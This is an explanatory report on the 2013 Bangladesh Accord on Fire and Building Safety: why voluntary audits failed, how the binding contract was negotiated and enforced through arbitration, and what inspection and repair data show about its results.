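# The 2013 Bangladesh Accord as a model of binding industry commitments

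## Why voluntary factory codes gave way to a contract

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year contract between clothing brands and trade unions. The two international union federations that signed it were IndustriALL Global Union and UNI Global Union. The parties signed in May 2013, within a month of the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka where several factories sewed clothes for foreign brands. *The Lesson of Rana Plaza*, by the Worker Rights Consortium, an American labour-monitoring group, puts the death toll at 1,138, while IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* puts it at 1,134. Under the contract, independent engineers inspected the factories, and owners had to repair the faults the engineers found. The unions could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration, a private hearing before agreed judges whose decisions national courts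 enforce.

Before 2013 the industry relied on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no outside party can enforce and that the company can change alone. A binding commitment is a promise that another party can enforce before a court or tribunal. SOMO's *Amidst the trend towards mandatory due diligence*, an opinion piece from a Dutch research group, points out that most of the major brands that bought from the factories that burned or collapsed in 2012 and 2013 had promised safe working conditions in some policy or code, but all of those promises were voluntary.

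### Codes of conduct and social audits

Clothing brands generally do not own the factories that make their clothes. They order from independent manufacturers, often through agents, and a manufacturer may subcontract part of the order. In Bangladesh, then the largest clothing exporter after China, the state did little to police these manufacturers. Its labour inspectorate had fewer than 100 inspectors for more than 24,000 factories of all kinds.

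Codes of conduct were supposed to fill that gap, and labour campaigners were among the first to press for them. Claeson (2015), in *Emerging from the Tragedies in Bangladesh*, dates the practice to 1991, when Levi Strauss became the first global clothing company to adopt a code for its suppliers' workplaces. Brands checked factories against their own codes through social audits, which the brand or the factory usually paid for.

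Walmart's *Standards for Suppliers Manual* (2012) describes how one very large buyer ran the system. The supplier requested the audit and paid the fee, and audit firms approved by Walmart did most of the visits. The auditor toured the factory, read wage and hours records, and interviewed 5% of the workers, with a minimum of five and a maximum of 20. Walmart's fire safety standards called for clear aisles, unlocked exits, working extinguishers, an evacuation plan and at least one drill a year. Afterwards the managers signed a list of violations, and the audit firm sent the full report to Walmart.

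Walmart then rated the factory green, yellow, orange or red. Orange meant that the auditors had found high-risk violations. Walmart still released an orange-rated factory's orders for shipment and let its own buyers place new ones, and the auditors returned within six months. After three orange ratings in two years, Walmart suspended the factory for one year, though the factory could still ship goods due to go out within 180 days of the audit. Walmart cancelled existing orders outright only when it failed a factory, for reasons such as child labour or hazardous working conditions.

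An auditor in this position has little reason to look for problems that are expensive to fix. Claeson, a labour-rights advocate, cites a large literature on this conflict of interest, in which auditors report the violations their clients expect or are willing to address. He also cites the economist Richard Locke, who analysed 800 audits of Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had little effect on compliance. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, the brands' checklists never even included structural integrity or the enclosure of exit stairwells, which keeps smoke and flame out of the escape route.

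A brand that found a danger in a factory could stop buying from it, which protected the brand but left the workers at risk. In February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory killed 21 people. H&M had inspected the factory four months earlier, and an industry certification body had passed it. Some buyers said afterwards that they had noticed safety risks and withdrawn their orders, but the factory had carried on with other customers. The buyers who withdrew had not told the other buyers or the authorities, according to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), an account by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two labour-rights groups that helped to negotiate the Accord.

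### Tazreen and Rana Plaza

On 24 November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a nine-storey factory in Dhaka, killed at least 112 people. The alarms sounded, but managers told workers to go back to work, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2012), a case file on the fire. The building had no external emergency exits. Walmart's auditors had visited at least three times in 2011 and 2012, according to the WSR Network, which promotes enforceable agreements between workers and brands. Colorlines' *Walmart Ignored Deadly 'High Risks' at Bangladeshi Factory* reported that Walmart had rated the factory orange in May 2011.

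Walmart replied that it had removed Tazreen from its approved list months before the fire and that a supplier had sent work there against its wishes. Lahiri and al-Mahmood's (2012) Wall Street Journal article *Bangladesh* supports part of this account. A Walmart supplier placed an order with a manufacturer called Simco in late October, and a Simco executive said the company had subcontracted it without Walmart's authorisation. But factory documents described in The Nation's *Documents Undermine Walmart Account on Deadly Bangladesh Fire* indicate that at least three suppliers had used Tazreen for Walmart goods in the past year, and that five of its 14 production lines were making them in mid-September. Even if Walmart's account is entirely right, its auditors had recorded serious problems 18 months before the fire and nobody had made the building safe.

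Rana Plaza was worse built and no better inspected. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) traces its history from the record of a Canadian lawsuit. The developer built it in 2006 on a former pond, without proper approvals, as six floors of shops and offices. The structure was too weak for the weight and vibration of industrial machinery. Builders later added two floors and had nearly finished a ninth by April 2013. On 23 April cracks appeared in the columns and officials ordered everyone out. The owner, Sohel Rana, then announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers ordered their workers back. The next morning the power failed, diesel generators started on the upper floors, and at about nine o'clock the building collapsed.

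The defendant in that lawsuit was Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Its Joe Fresh clothes made up about half the work of New Wave, a manufacturer with about 1,600 workers in the building. Loblaw had hired the audit firm Bureau Veritas for a basic social audit, for which the factory paid US$1,200. Bureau Veritas would have checked construction and structural integrity for a further US$2,000, but Loblaw chose the cheaper audit. In two visits, in 2011 and 2012, the auditors listed 30 violations of Loblaw's code. They noted that New Wave could not produce its factory licence, and their 2011 report included photographs of the floors added on top of the original building. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up. A week after the collapse, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that the company's audits did not cover structural integrity.

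A second factory in the building, Phantom Apparel, was audited in June 2012 by an affiliate of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. The client belonged to the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a group of mostly European companies that share one code and one database of audit results. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) maintains that construction defects were outside the scope of the audit and that social auditors are not trained in structural analysis. That is a fair description of the job, and BSCI also acknowledged that its audits did not cover building safety. But according to *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that brought a complaint over the audit, the audit report called the quality of the building's construction good. Other BSCI members could look up a factory's results in the database, so a buyer might well have been reassured by a judgement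 the auditor was not qualified to make.

Injured workers and bereaved families had little success when they tried to turn the codes into legal duties. Loblaw had written its code into its contract with the supplier that passed work to New Wave. The code required factories to be safe, but it only gave Loblaw the right to act if they were not, and workers could not force Loblaw to use that right. An Ontario judge dismissed the negligence claim in 2017, finding that Loblaw was not responsible for New Wave's employees and did not control their conditions. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the auditor owed the workers no duty of care because it had never undertaken to inspect the structure. Doorey objects that a company with no control over its suppliers has no means of carrying out a code. The objection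 has force against the code as a safety measure, but Loblaw had made no legal promise to the workers.

### Why no brand paid for repairs alone

Factory safety in Bangladesh was a collective action problem. Every buyer stood to gain from safer factories, but none had a good commercial reason to pay for them alone. Suppose five brands each buy a fifth of a factory's output, and the building needs new fire doors and stronger columns. If one brand pays higher prices to cover the work, the other four get a safer supplier for nothing and can undercut that brand in the shops. If the brand instead threatens to leave, the owner risks losing a fifth of his orders. That may cost him less than the repairs, and he can look for another buyer. The threat is serious only if all five brands make it together, because he would then lose all his orders.

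Tazreen fitted the pattern, with C&A, Disney, Li & Fung, Sears and Walmart among its customers. The brands' own account of their position fitted it too. At a meeting in Dhaka in April 2011, unions and campaigners proposed that buyers pay suppliers enough to make their buildings safe. In a document attached to the minutes, officials from Walmart and Gap replied that the proposal involved 4,500 factories, many of which needed costly work, and that "it is not financially feasible for the brands to make such investments." Walmart later told The Nation that the remarks were out of context, and said it accepted the cost of meeting its standards as part of the cost of the goods it bought.

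Weak bargaining power does not explain everything, however. Loblaw bought half of New Wave's output, which gave it an unusually strong position for a buyer, and still did nothing about 30 violations. It could have asked for a missing licence without help from rival brands, but nobody could hold it to its own code. An agreement among many buyers would have dealt with the problem of costs and leverage, but to deal with a case like Loblaw's, it also had to give somebody outside the companies the power to enforce it.

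### From the 2012 memorandum to the 2013 contract

Unions and labour-rights groups had been drafting such an agreement for three years before Rana Plaza fell. In April 2010, after the Garib & Garib fire, they published a list of demands to buyers that already included a structural review of every multi-storey factory and public inspection reports. In December 2010 another fire killed 29 workers at That's It Sportswear, a supplier to Gap, PVH and several other American companies. The Dhaka meeting of April 2011 produced a draft memorandum of understanding. Most of the companies then gradually dropped out, leaving Gap and PVH, and later the German retailer Tchibo, in separate talks.

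PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein, signed the memorandum in March 2012, and Tchibo signed a more developed version in September. The memorandum was to take effect only once at least four major buyers had joined, which protected early signatories from bearing the cost alone. But the programme could not start with only two signatures, and every other brand could wait to see who signed next.

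Gap might have been the third company to sign. It had contributed to the text, but in October 2012 it withdrew and announced its own safety programme. According to Treasury & Risk (2012), it objected to higher prices and to publishing the names of its factories. Its main objection was to enforceability, and Claeson quotes its negotiators as telling the labour side that it could not take on "legally binding commitments that don't exist right now." A legal adviser to the American retailers' trade federation said that retailers feared liability for whatever went wrong in a global supply chain. The labour negotiators thought that without enforceability the programme would last only as long as Gap's executives wanted it to.

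The Tazreen fire came seven weeks later, but no new signatories joined. In December Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed a separate plan, which the German development agency GIZ took up. It shared some aims with the memorandum but had no binding way to settle disputes and did not commit buyers on prices or continued orders. The two groups agreed to meet in Geneva on 29 April 2013 to look for a common text. Rana Plaza collapsed five days before the meeting.

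The meeting went ahead and set up a drafting committee, but its members soon disagreed. On 5 May the unions and their allies issued their own text, now called the Accord, and gave brands until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost 40 companies followed within days. *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, from the International Accord, which now runs the successor agreement, puts the number of first signatories at 40 brands; IndustriALL gives 43, from 13 countries. By 4 July, 67 companies had signed.

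Most of what the companies signed in 2013 was already in the 2012 text. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network compared the two and found independent inspection, public reports, prices that allow for repairs and binding arbitration in both. In the new version, the programme ran for five years instead of two, brands had more ways to help finance repairs, and the campaign groups became witnesses instead of parties. These concessions to the companies were real but left the enforceable core of the 2012 text in place, and it was the disaster that led the companies to sign.

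It is harder to say why Rana Plaza had this effect when Tazreen had not. Rana Plaza killed ten times as many people and drew far more press attention. H&M's decision probably mattered too, because smaller brands no longer risked paying for safety alone once the biggest buyer had joined. But the announcements came just before the unions' deadline, so some companies may have decided before H&M announced its decision.

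No law obliged brands to join the Accord, so signing it was as voluntary as adopting a code of conduct had been. Walmart and Gap refused, and in July 2013 they helped found a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as parties. Brands that signed the Accord could no longer drop or rewrite their obligations on their own during the five-year term, and the unions could take them to arbitration if they tried.

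## What brands had to do, and what was repaired

### The duties in the 2013 text

Signatory brands did not own the factories, so they promised to make their suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, and to stop buying from any supplier that refused. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) also required brands to disclose every factory in the country that made their clothes, including subcontractors. The programme published the names in one combined list, which did not show which brand bought from which factory.

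Each brand sorted its factories into three tiers. Tier 1 factories had to make up at least about 30% of the brand's yearly volume from Bangladesh, and they received inspections, repairs and fire safety training. Tier 2 covered the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, which received inspections and repairs. Tiers 1 and 2 together had to make up about 65% of volume. Tier 3 covered factories that received occasional orders or sold the brand less than 10% of their output. Inspectors checked these only for high risks, but a factory that failed the check was then treated like a Tier 2 factory.

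A brand buying 100 units a year had to place factories making at least about 30 of them in Tier 1, and at least about 65 in Tiers 1 and 2 together, which left no more than about 35 for Tier 3. The brand also paid a fee in proportion to its share of all the signatories' volume. The fee went towards inspectors and trainers, not repairs. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), a report from a labour-rights centre at Penn State University, puts the programme's budget at about $11 million a year. If the signatories together bought 10,000 units, a brand buying 100 of them would owe roughly 1% of the budget, or $110,000. A brand buying 1,000 would owe $1.1 million on the same arithmetic, but the contract capped the fee at $500,000 a year.

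The Steering Committee, on which unions and brands had an equal number of seats, appointed a Safety Inspector who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Brands still paid for inspections, as they often had for social audits, but a single brand could no longer choose the inspector or buy a cheaper inspection. A brand could offer its own inspection programme for approval, but the inspector's staff still had to visit each factory at least once.

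The inspector had two weeks to write a report and share it with the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands. The report had to be published within six weeks, along with any repair plan. If the building was in severe and imminent danger, the inspector had to tell the managers, the workers' representatives and the unions immediately. These rules stopped brands from keeping known dangers to themselves, as some buyers had before the Garib & Garib fire.

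Signatory brands then had to require the repairs on a fixed schedule. If a factory closed for the work, they had to require it to keep its workers employed and paid for up to six months. They also had to make suppliers respect workers' right to refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe. This right is of little use to workers who expect to be fired for using it, so the contract also provided for a confidential complaints process and safety committees with at least half their members from the workforce. In July 2017, according to Anner, a committee member at a factory called Unique Designers complained of being fired for taking part. The Accord's staff investigated and required the factory to take the worker back, which it did.

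Article 22 required brands to negotiate terms that made it "financially feasible" for Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories to stay safe and complete their repairs. Brands could do this through prices, loans, joint investment, donor funds or direct payment, and the text specified no amount. Article 23 committed them to keep up their order volumes with these factories for two years, but only if the business was commercially viable for the brand, which left a lot of room for judgement.

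Article 21 set the penalty for suppliers. If a factory did not take part fully, each signatory brand that used it had to warn it and eventually end the relationship, so the factory risked losing all its signatory customers at once.

### Inspections and repairs

Engineers had finished 1,100 initial inspections by September 2014, sixteen months after the signing. By 30 November 2015 they had inspected 1,326 factories, and the Alliance had inspected another 274 that supplied brands in both programmes, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016). The engineers found a severe and imminent risk of structural failure in 29 buildings. They required the owners of just over 10% of factories to reduce the weight in the building at once, for example by moving stored goods or water tanks.

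Later figures come from Anner, from the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024) and from the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) of the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), the Bangladeshi body that took over the inspections in 2020.

| Date | Defects found | Engineers verified the repair | Verified, or reported by the factory | Factories behind schedule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
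| November 2015 | 95,293 | – | about 50% | 1,182 | Bangladesh Accord |
| March 2018 | 131,953 | 74% | 83% | 1,247 | Anner |
| September 2024 | 138,204 | 82% | 89% | 942 | International Accord |
| June 2026 | 156,325 | 81% | 88% | – | RMG Sustainability Council |

The 2024 row adds together separate counts for fire, electrical and structural defects. The RSC changed its method in January 2026, so the small drop in the last row is probably not meaningful. By the International Accord's count, the average was still 81% across 1,766 factories on 30 September 2026. The group of factories also changes between rows, as new ones join with long lists of defects and those that close or refuse to cooperate drop out. Factories' own reports are also less reliable than engineers' inspections. In 2015 the Accord's engineers found that around a fifth of reported repairs were missing or inadequate.

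Most of the early progress was in cheaper and simpler work. Anner reports that 97% of factories in 2013 had gates that could be locked or folded shut across an exit. By September 2024 inspectors had recorded such gates at 1,015 of the factories then covered, and only five still had them. By June 2026 engineers had verified 92% of electrical repairs, but only 55% of those on fire alarm systems and 52% of those on sprinklers and other fire suppression systems. These systems are expensive and complicated to install. In September 2024 only 526 of the 1,565 factories that needed a fire alarm system had one that engineers had passed as working. An 81% repair rate can therefore hide a serious danger, because a missing alarm system and a loose cable each count as one defect.

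Most factories have not finished all their initial repairs. Two had done so by November 2015, and 120 out of 1,699 by October 2017, according to the trade publication Just Style. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report* (2025) counts 655 out of 1,881 in November 2025, including some factories that had joined the programme without a signatory brand.

Factories routinely missed their repair deadlines. The number behind schedule has stayed near 1,000 for most of the programme's life. This overstates the delays, because a single overdue item puts a factory in this group and new factories keep joining. But new arrivals explain only part of the backlog. Of 755 factories first inspected in 2014, 352 had finished their initial repairs ten years later, 259 were still working on them, and 144 had lost the right to supply signatory brands because they would not carry out their repair plans.

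The brands rarely used the final penalty at first. By November 2015 they had cut off only seven factories, while 1,182 were behind schedule. The number cut off reached 96 by March 2018 and 241 by September 2024. In practice, owners could be years late and keep their customers if they were making some progress. A stricter rule would have ended orders at most of the factories in the programme, so the deadlines were never as firm as the Accord's text suggests.

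Repair rates don't capture some of the gains. By September 2024 the programme had required temporary evacuations at 91 factories, mostly because of cracks in columns and walls or damage found after fires. Production also moved out of multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza. Anner counts 155 Accord factories in such buildings in 2014 and 79 in 2018.

### Who paid for the repairs

By November 2015 the Accord had received confirmation of 1,020 finance plans, but brands had officially reported giving assistance in only 14 cases. Both sides of the Steering Committee thought the true number was higher. Some factories that described themselves as self-financing were receiving advance payments, better prices or guaranteed orders. The two sides disagreed about whether lack of money was a major cause of the delays.

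Factories could also formally ask for help, and by September 2024, 195 of those then covered had done so. The International Accord counted 78 requests as resolved and 71 as dismissed, and another 44 had lapsed because the factory had closed, moved or become ineligible. A separate repair fund committed $1.4 million to 21 factories, about $67,000 each. Eleven completed the work, and nine lost their grants for failing to complete it. One supplier quoted in the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* received a grant for 75% of the cost of its fire system and an interest-free loan from its buyer for the rest. The International Accord chose that testimonial, and most owners probably did much worse.

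Article 22 was meant to help factories afford repairs, but the prices suppliers received fell. Anner's team surveyed 223 suppliers between March 2016 and March 2017 and found that the average price per item, before shipping, had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. Profit margins had shrunk by 13.3%. The survey is better evidence here than the 13% price fall since Rana Plaza that is often cited from Anner's report, because that figure is for trousers exported to the United States, where most of the large buyers had stayed out of the Accord. The survey also found a drop of about 9% for European buyers. It does not separate signatory brands from others, and the suppliers were not a fully random sample. Still, if brands had been paying for repairs through prices on any scale, the survey would probably show some sign of it. Factory owners seem to have borne most of the cost, and the unions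 later took two brands to arbitration partly over article 22.

### The Alliance as a comparison

Gap and Walmart had stayed out of the Accord mainly because they feared litigation, since an American court could have enforced an arbitration award against them. Supporters of the Accord replied, correctly, that companies of this size routinely sign commercial contracts with arbitration clauses. The companies also faced a financial risk beyond the arbitration clause, because the Accord capped the annual fee but not what article 22 might cost a buyer with hundreds of suppliers.

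The Alliance, which 28 mostly North American companies joined, resembled the Accord in most technical respects. It ran for five years, inspected factories, published its progress, trained workers and suspended suppliers that did not make repairs. Experts from the two groups drafted a common safety standard. The Alliance called the agreement its members signed binding, but unions could not bring a claim under it. The Alliance's board, which included executives from Gap and Walmart, enforced the agreement and could expel a member by a two-thirds vote.

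On the available numbers, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord. It had started with more than 700 factories. In 2017, according to Textile Focus' *Alliance will leave Bangladesh in July next year*, 234 of them had completed all the material items in their repair plans and the Alliance had suspended 162 others. In October of that year, 120 of the Accord's 1,699 factories had finished their repairs. The measures differ because the Accord counted every initial defect and the Alliance only the material ones, but the gap is large enough that supporters of binding agreements should not ignore it.

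The comparison cannot show whether making the commitments binding affected repairs. Companies chose which programme to join, and the Alliance's members may have had larger or better-equipped suppliers. Hundreds of factories supplied both groups, so an owner might have bought fire doors because of either one. The Alliance also began two months after the Accord, with the public watching both, and might have been weaker without a rival. Both programmes differed from the old social audits in that engineers inspected the structure, many buyers acted on the same findings, and a factory could lose all of those buyers at once. The repair figures are better evidence for the effect of these shared features than for the effect of the unions' power to sue.

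The programmes differed in how long they lasted. The Alliance planned to leave in July 2018, when its term ended. The Accord's parties negotiated an extension to 2021, which 121 companies had joined by March 2018. Joining was voluntary, so the extension is also weak evidence about the effect of legal force.

Random assignment would provide stronger evidence, and the economist Laura Boudreau describes one such trial in the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*. Working with the Alliance, she randomly varied which suppliers came under its programme to enforce Bangladesh's 2013 law on safety committees. This separates the effect of buyer pressure from other changes after Rana Plaza. However, all the suppliers sold to the same coalition, so the trial could not test whether a contract with unions adds anything to that pressure.

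### Wages, working conditions and deaths

In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) studied garment workers as a whole. They used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labor Force Survey and a synthetic control, which compares the affected group with a weighted mix of other groups chosen because they had followed a similar path beforehand. They found that working conditions improved after the reforms. Women's wages rose at first and then fell in the longer run, as did workers' chances of having a formal contract. The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and buyers' reluctance to use small subcontractors, so neither the improvement nor the losses can be attributed to the Accord alone.

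Anner reports that after Rana Plaza the monthly minimum wage rose from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, then worth $68. By February 2018 it was worth $63.60, which he calls a 6.47% fall in real wages. But his calculation accounts only for the exchange rate, not for rising prices in Bangladesh, so workers on the minimum probably lost more. The Accord contained no promise about wages, and buyers kept pressing suppliers for lower prices even as buildings became safer.

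Repairing a column or unlocking a gate lowers the risk of death, so tens of thousands of such repairs probably saved some lives, but these numbers don't measure how many. Estimating that would require knowing how many fires and collapses would have happened without the repairs. Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are so rare that years without another one are weak evidence that the repairs worked.

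An earthquake on 21 November 2025 was a small test of the buildings. The RSC's engineers found cracks at several covered factories and recorded no deaths from the earthquake. However, the RSC cites a news report that about 80 workers went to hospital after a panicked evacuation at one group of factories, where engineers saw no structural distress. The engineers blamed a lack of earthquake preparation, which building repairs do not provide.

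Many factories were never in the programme. Anner estimates that the industry had more than 4,000 suppliers and four million workers in the mid-2010s, and the Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers in September 2026. It therefore reached well over half the workforce but fewer than half the factories. Factories supplying non-signatory brands or the home market depend on government inspectors, who lagged far behind on repairs, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people. The International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026) attributes the deaths to locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, no signatory brand had listed the premises.

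The 241 factories that lost their signatory customers are a harder case, because inspectors had already found the defects. These factories could still sell to buyers outside the agreement. Under the 2013 text, brands were to make reasonable efforts to find safe jobs for workers dismissed when orders stopped, but they had no duty to people who kept working in the same building for other buyers.

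## How the contract was enforced, and where its force ran out

The unions could bring claims only against brands, because factory owners had not signed the Accord. Workers could use its disputes clause only through a signatory union. The signatory unions were the two global unions and, according to the International Accord, eight Bangladeshi unions.

### How a claim worked

Under Article 5 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, a union or brand with a complaint first petitioned the Steering Committee, which had up to three union members, up to three brand members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. If a brand lost and refused to comply, the unions could ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. The New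 York Convention, a 1958 treaty, obliges courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with few exceptions.

This put the unions in a much better legal position than the Rana Plaza victims who sued Loblaw, because the unions only had to show that a brand had broken a promise to them.

The clause was badly drafted, however. It did not name the contract's governing law or a seat, which is the place whose courts supervise an arbitration. It also did not say who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the two sides could not agree. It referred to the Model Law of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, for procedure, but the Model Law is a template for countries writing their own arbitration statutes and was never meant to set the procedure for a single case.

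Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, a blog post published just after the signing, warned that no obvious court could compel a brand to arbitrate if it refused. It added that the New York Convention probably applied only to arbitration awards, so unions that won in the Steering Committee might still have to arbitrate to get a decision that a court would enforce. It predicted that the parties would manage somehow despite these problems.

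The first arbitrations went ahead only because the brands cooperated. Both brands complained of deficiencies in article 5 of the Accord but agreed to arbitrate these disputes under UNCITRAL's Arbitration Rules, which provide a full set of procedures. The parties also agreed on The Hague as the seat and on the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental body based there, to administer the cases. They never agreed on the governing law. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) reports that the brands argued for Bangladeshi law and the unions for Dutch law, and that the cases ended before the tribunal had to choose. A more hostile brand could probably have contested these points in court for months before the factories were discussed.

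The 2018 Accord fixed most of this by adopting the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, setting the seat in The Hague, naming the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator and specifying Dutch law.

### The two arbitrations of 2016

The unions accused two brands of breaking article 12, on scheduled repairs, and article 22, on making those repairs affordable.

The Steering Committee appointed one brand member and one union member to investigate each charge. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) describes how both charges ended without a decision on their merits. In the first case, the committee did agree on the principle that a brand was responsible for repairs at any factory on its active list within 30 days of the factory's inspection, even if it bought through an importer or agent. In the second, the two investigators agreed that the company had no systematic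 way of managing repairs until early 2016. But the full committee's three brand members found that the charge had no merit, its three union members found that it did, and the chair did not break the tie.

The unions filed for arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. They asked the tribunal to declare that the brands had broken the Accord and to order them to pay the cost of repairs into an account held by a neutral party, as well as hazard pay for workers. The same three arbitrators heard both cases. Each side named one, and the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) chose the third.

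Both brands denied the charges and argued that the tribunal should not hear them, because Article 5 allowed an appeal against a "decision" of the Steering Committee and a split committee had not made one. If the tribunal had accepted this, the brand members could have blocked any claim by voting together. On 4 September 2017 it ruled that the claims were admissible. It reasoned that Article 5 did not say what form a decision had to take, and that a 21-day limit did not suggest a long written judgment. It found that the committee had made a decision by investigating the charges, discussing them and telling each brand the outcome in writing.

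The two sides also disagreed about confidentiality. The unions wanted to publish the brands' names, the written arguments and any award. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret, saying disclosure alone would irreparably damage their reputations. They also pointed out that the Accord kept secret which brand bought from which factory. The tribunal found a genuine public interest in a contract that affected more than two million workers, but it accepted that the Accord's text protected some information about brands. It let the PCA publish basic facts about the cases and edited versions of its rulings, without the brands' names.

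The next dispute was about money. The claims involved hundreds of factories, and the unions did not want to argue about each one separately. They proposed that the tribunal set one total for repairs and another for hazard pay, which factories and workers would draw on later. The brands wanted a ruling on liability first. On 19 September 2017 the tribunal compromised by asking both sides how it should calculate compensation, but not yet how much was due.

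Both brands settled before the hearing, so the tribunal never decided the claims against them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that, in the first case, the tribunal had told the parties to hand over certain documents by 21 November 2017. The parties suspended the case two days after that deadline and reported a settlement on 15 December. The second brand settled on 18 January 2018, eight days after another order about documents and about two months before the hearing. The timing suggests that disclosure and the approaching hearing put pressure on the brands, although the unions had documents to hand over too.

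The cases stayed open after the settlements. The brands had until 30 April 2018 to meet certain conditions, and from 15 May either side could restart the proceedings. In June the parties confirmed that both brands had done what they agreed to do. The tribunal closed the cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). It never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord, and its secrecy order remains in force.

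### What the settlements achieved

The amount of the first settlement is not public. The second was for $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 went to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. The repair money averages at most about $13,300 per factory. The Accord's own repair fund committed about five times as much to each factory it helped.

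The unions presented the settlements as proof that a binding contract can hold multinational companies to account. IndustriALL reports that the claim against the second brand spurred several of its suppliers to speed up repairs, and that one went from about 50% of repairs completed to more than 90% in a year. But many of the brand's other suppliers were still near 50%, and repair rates were rising across the programme at the time, so one factory's improvement is weak evidence of the claim's effect. The cases may have had more effect on brands that the unions never sued, but nobody has measured this. Levine and Ambast note that more than 180 brands signed the 2018 Accord in its first months, so the arbitrations evidently did not deter companies from signing. The signings could also mean that most brands did not expect to face a claim themselves.

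Arbitration was probably a weak threat. The unions brought two cases in five years under a contract with more than 200 brands, even though most factories were behind schedule. When they filed the second case, none of the accused brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs. Few factories anywhere in the programme had finished by then, so the unions could probably have brought the same charge against many other brands.

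Cost may explain why the unions did not bring more cases. The American law firm Covington & Burling represented them without charge through several rounds of written argument and expert reports, but the unions still had to deposit €150,000 towards the costs of the tribunal and the PCA, and eventually paid half of those costs. Few unions could pay commercial legal fees for a dispute of this length, and they cannot count on free lawyers every time.

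Secrecy weakened the threat further, because customers and investors could not punish a company without knowing its name. Without a ruling on article 22, the next brand could again dispute what "financially feasible" meant. No later arbitration under the Accord or its successors seems to have become public, though a claim that settled early might never become public.

The settlements show that the clause worked well enough to make two reluctant companies pay, but not that the threat of arbitration prompted most of the repairs. Factory owners who did not make repairs also risked losing their signatory customers, whether or not a tribunal was involved.

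### Dangers the inspections missed

Arbitration could enforce only the duties in the contract, and these did not cover every danger in a factory. On 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord's engineers had inspected. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Bangladesh Factory Explosion Shows Need to Expand Accord Inspections to Boilers* (2017) reports at least 10 deaths. According to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*, the owner had finished every fire and structural repair except the sprinklers, and had built fire separation around the boiler room. But the Accord did not inspect boilers at the time, because that was the government's job.

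A more recent explosion, on 20 September 2026, is harder to classify. Gas cylinders blew up at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka. Ahmed (2026), in *How did the cylinder truck explode at Ashulia?*, reports that the pressure in the gas pipeline was low, so the factory took gas from lorries loaded with cylinders, which the fire service calls illegal. Seven or eight of these lorries, each carrying 25 to 30 cylinders, had parked beside the factory wall. Fire officials suspected that one of the cylinders, which were past their expiry date, had burst. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) gives a different possible cause, a spark from an electric supply line near the boundary. It reports at least nine deaths, up from the seven Ahmed reported the day after the explosion.

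The International Accord has not said whether its programme covered the factory. It seems to have done so, because engineers from the RSC, which now runs the inspections, examined the site, and the statement draws on discussions with members of the factory's safety committee. If Pretty Composite was covered, whether the explosion points to a failing in the inspections depends on its cause. Inspectors check electrical systems, but a lorry full of old cylinders could arrive long after an inspection.

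### The factory owners, the government and the RSC

Factory owners had several reasons to resent the Accord. Foreign companies and unions had negotiated it, and owners had no seat on the Steering Committee that ran it. Yet its inspectors could order costly repairs and cut an owner off from more than 200 customers. Opponents saw it as a foreign regulator operating inside Bangladesh without state authority. Owners also seem to have borne most of the cost.

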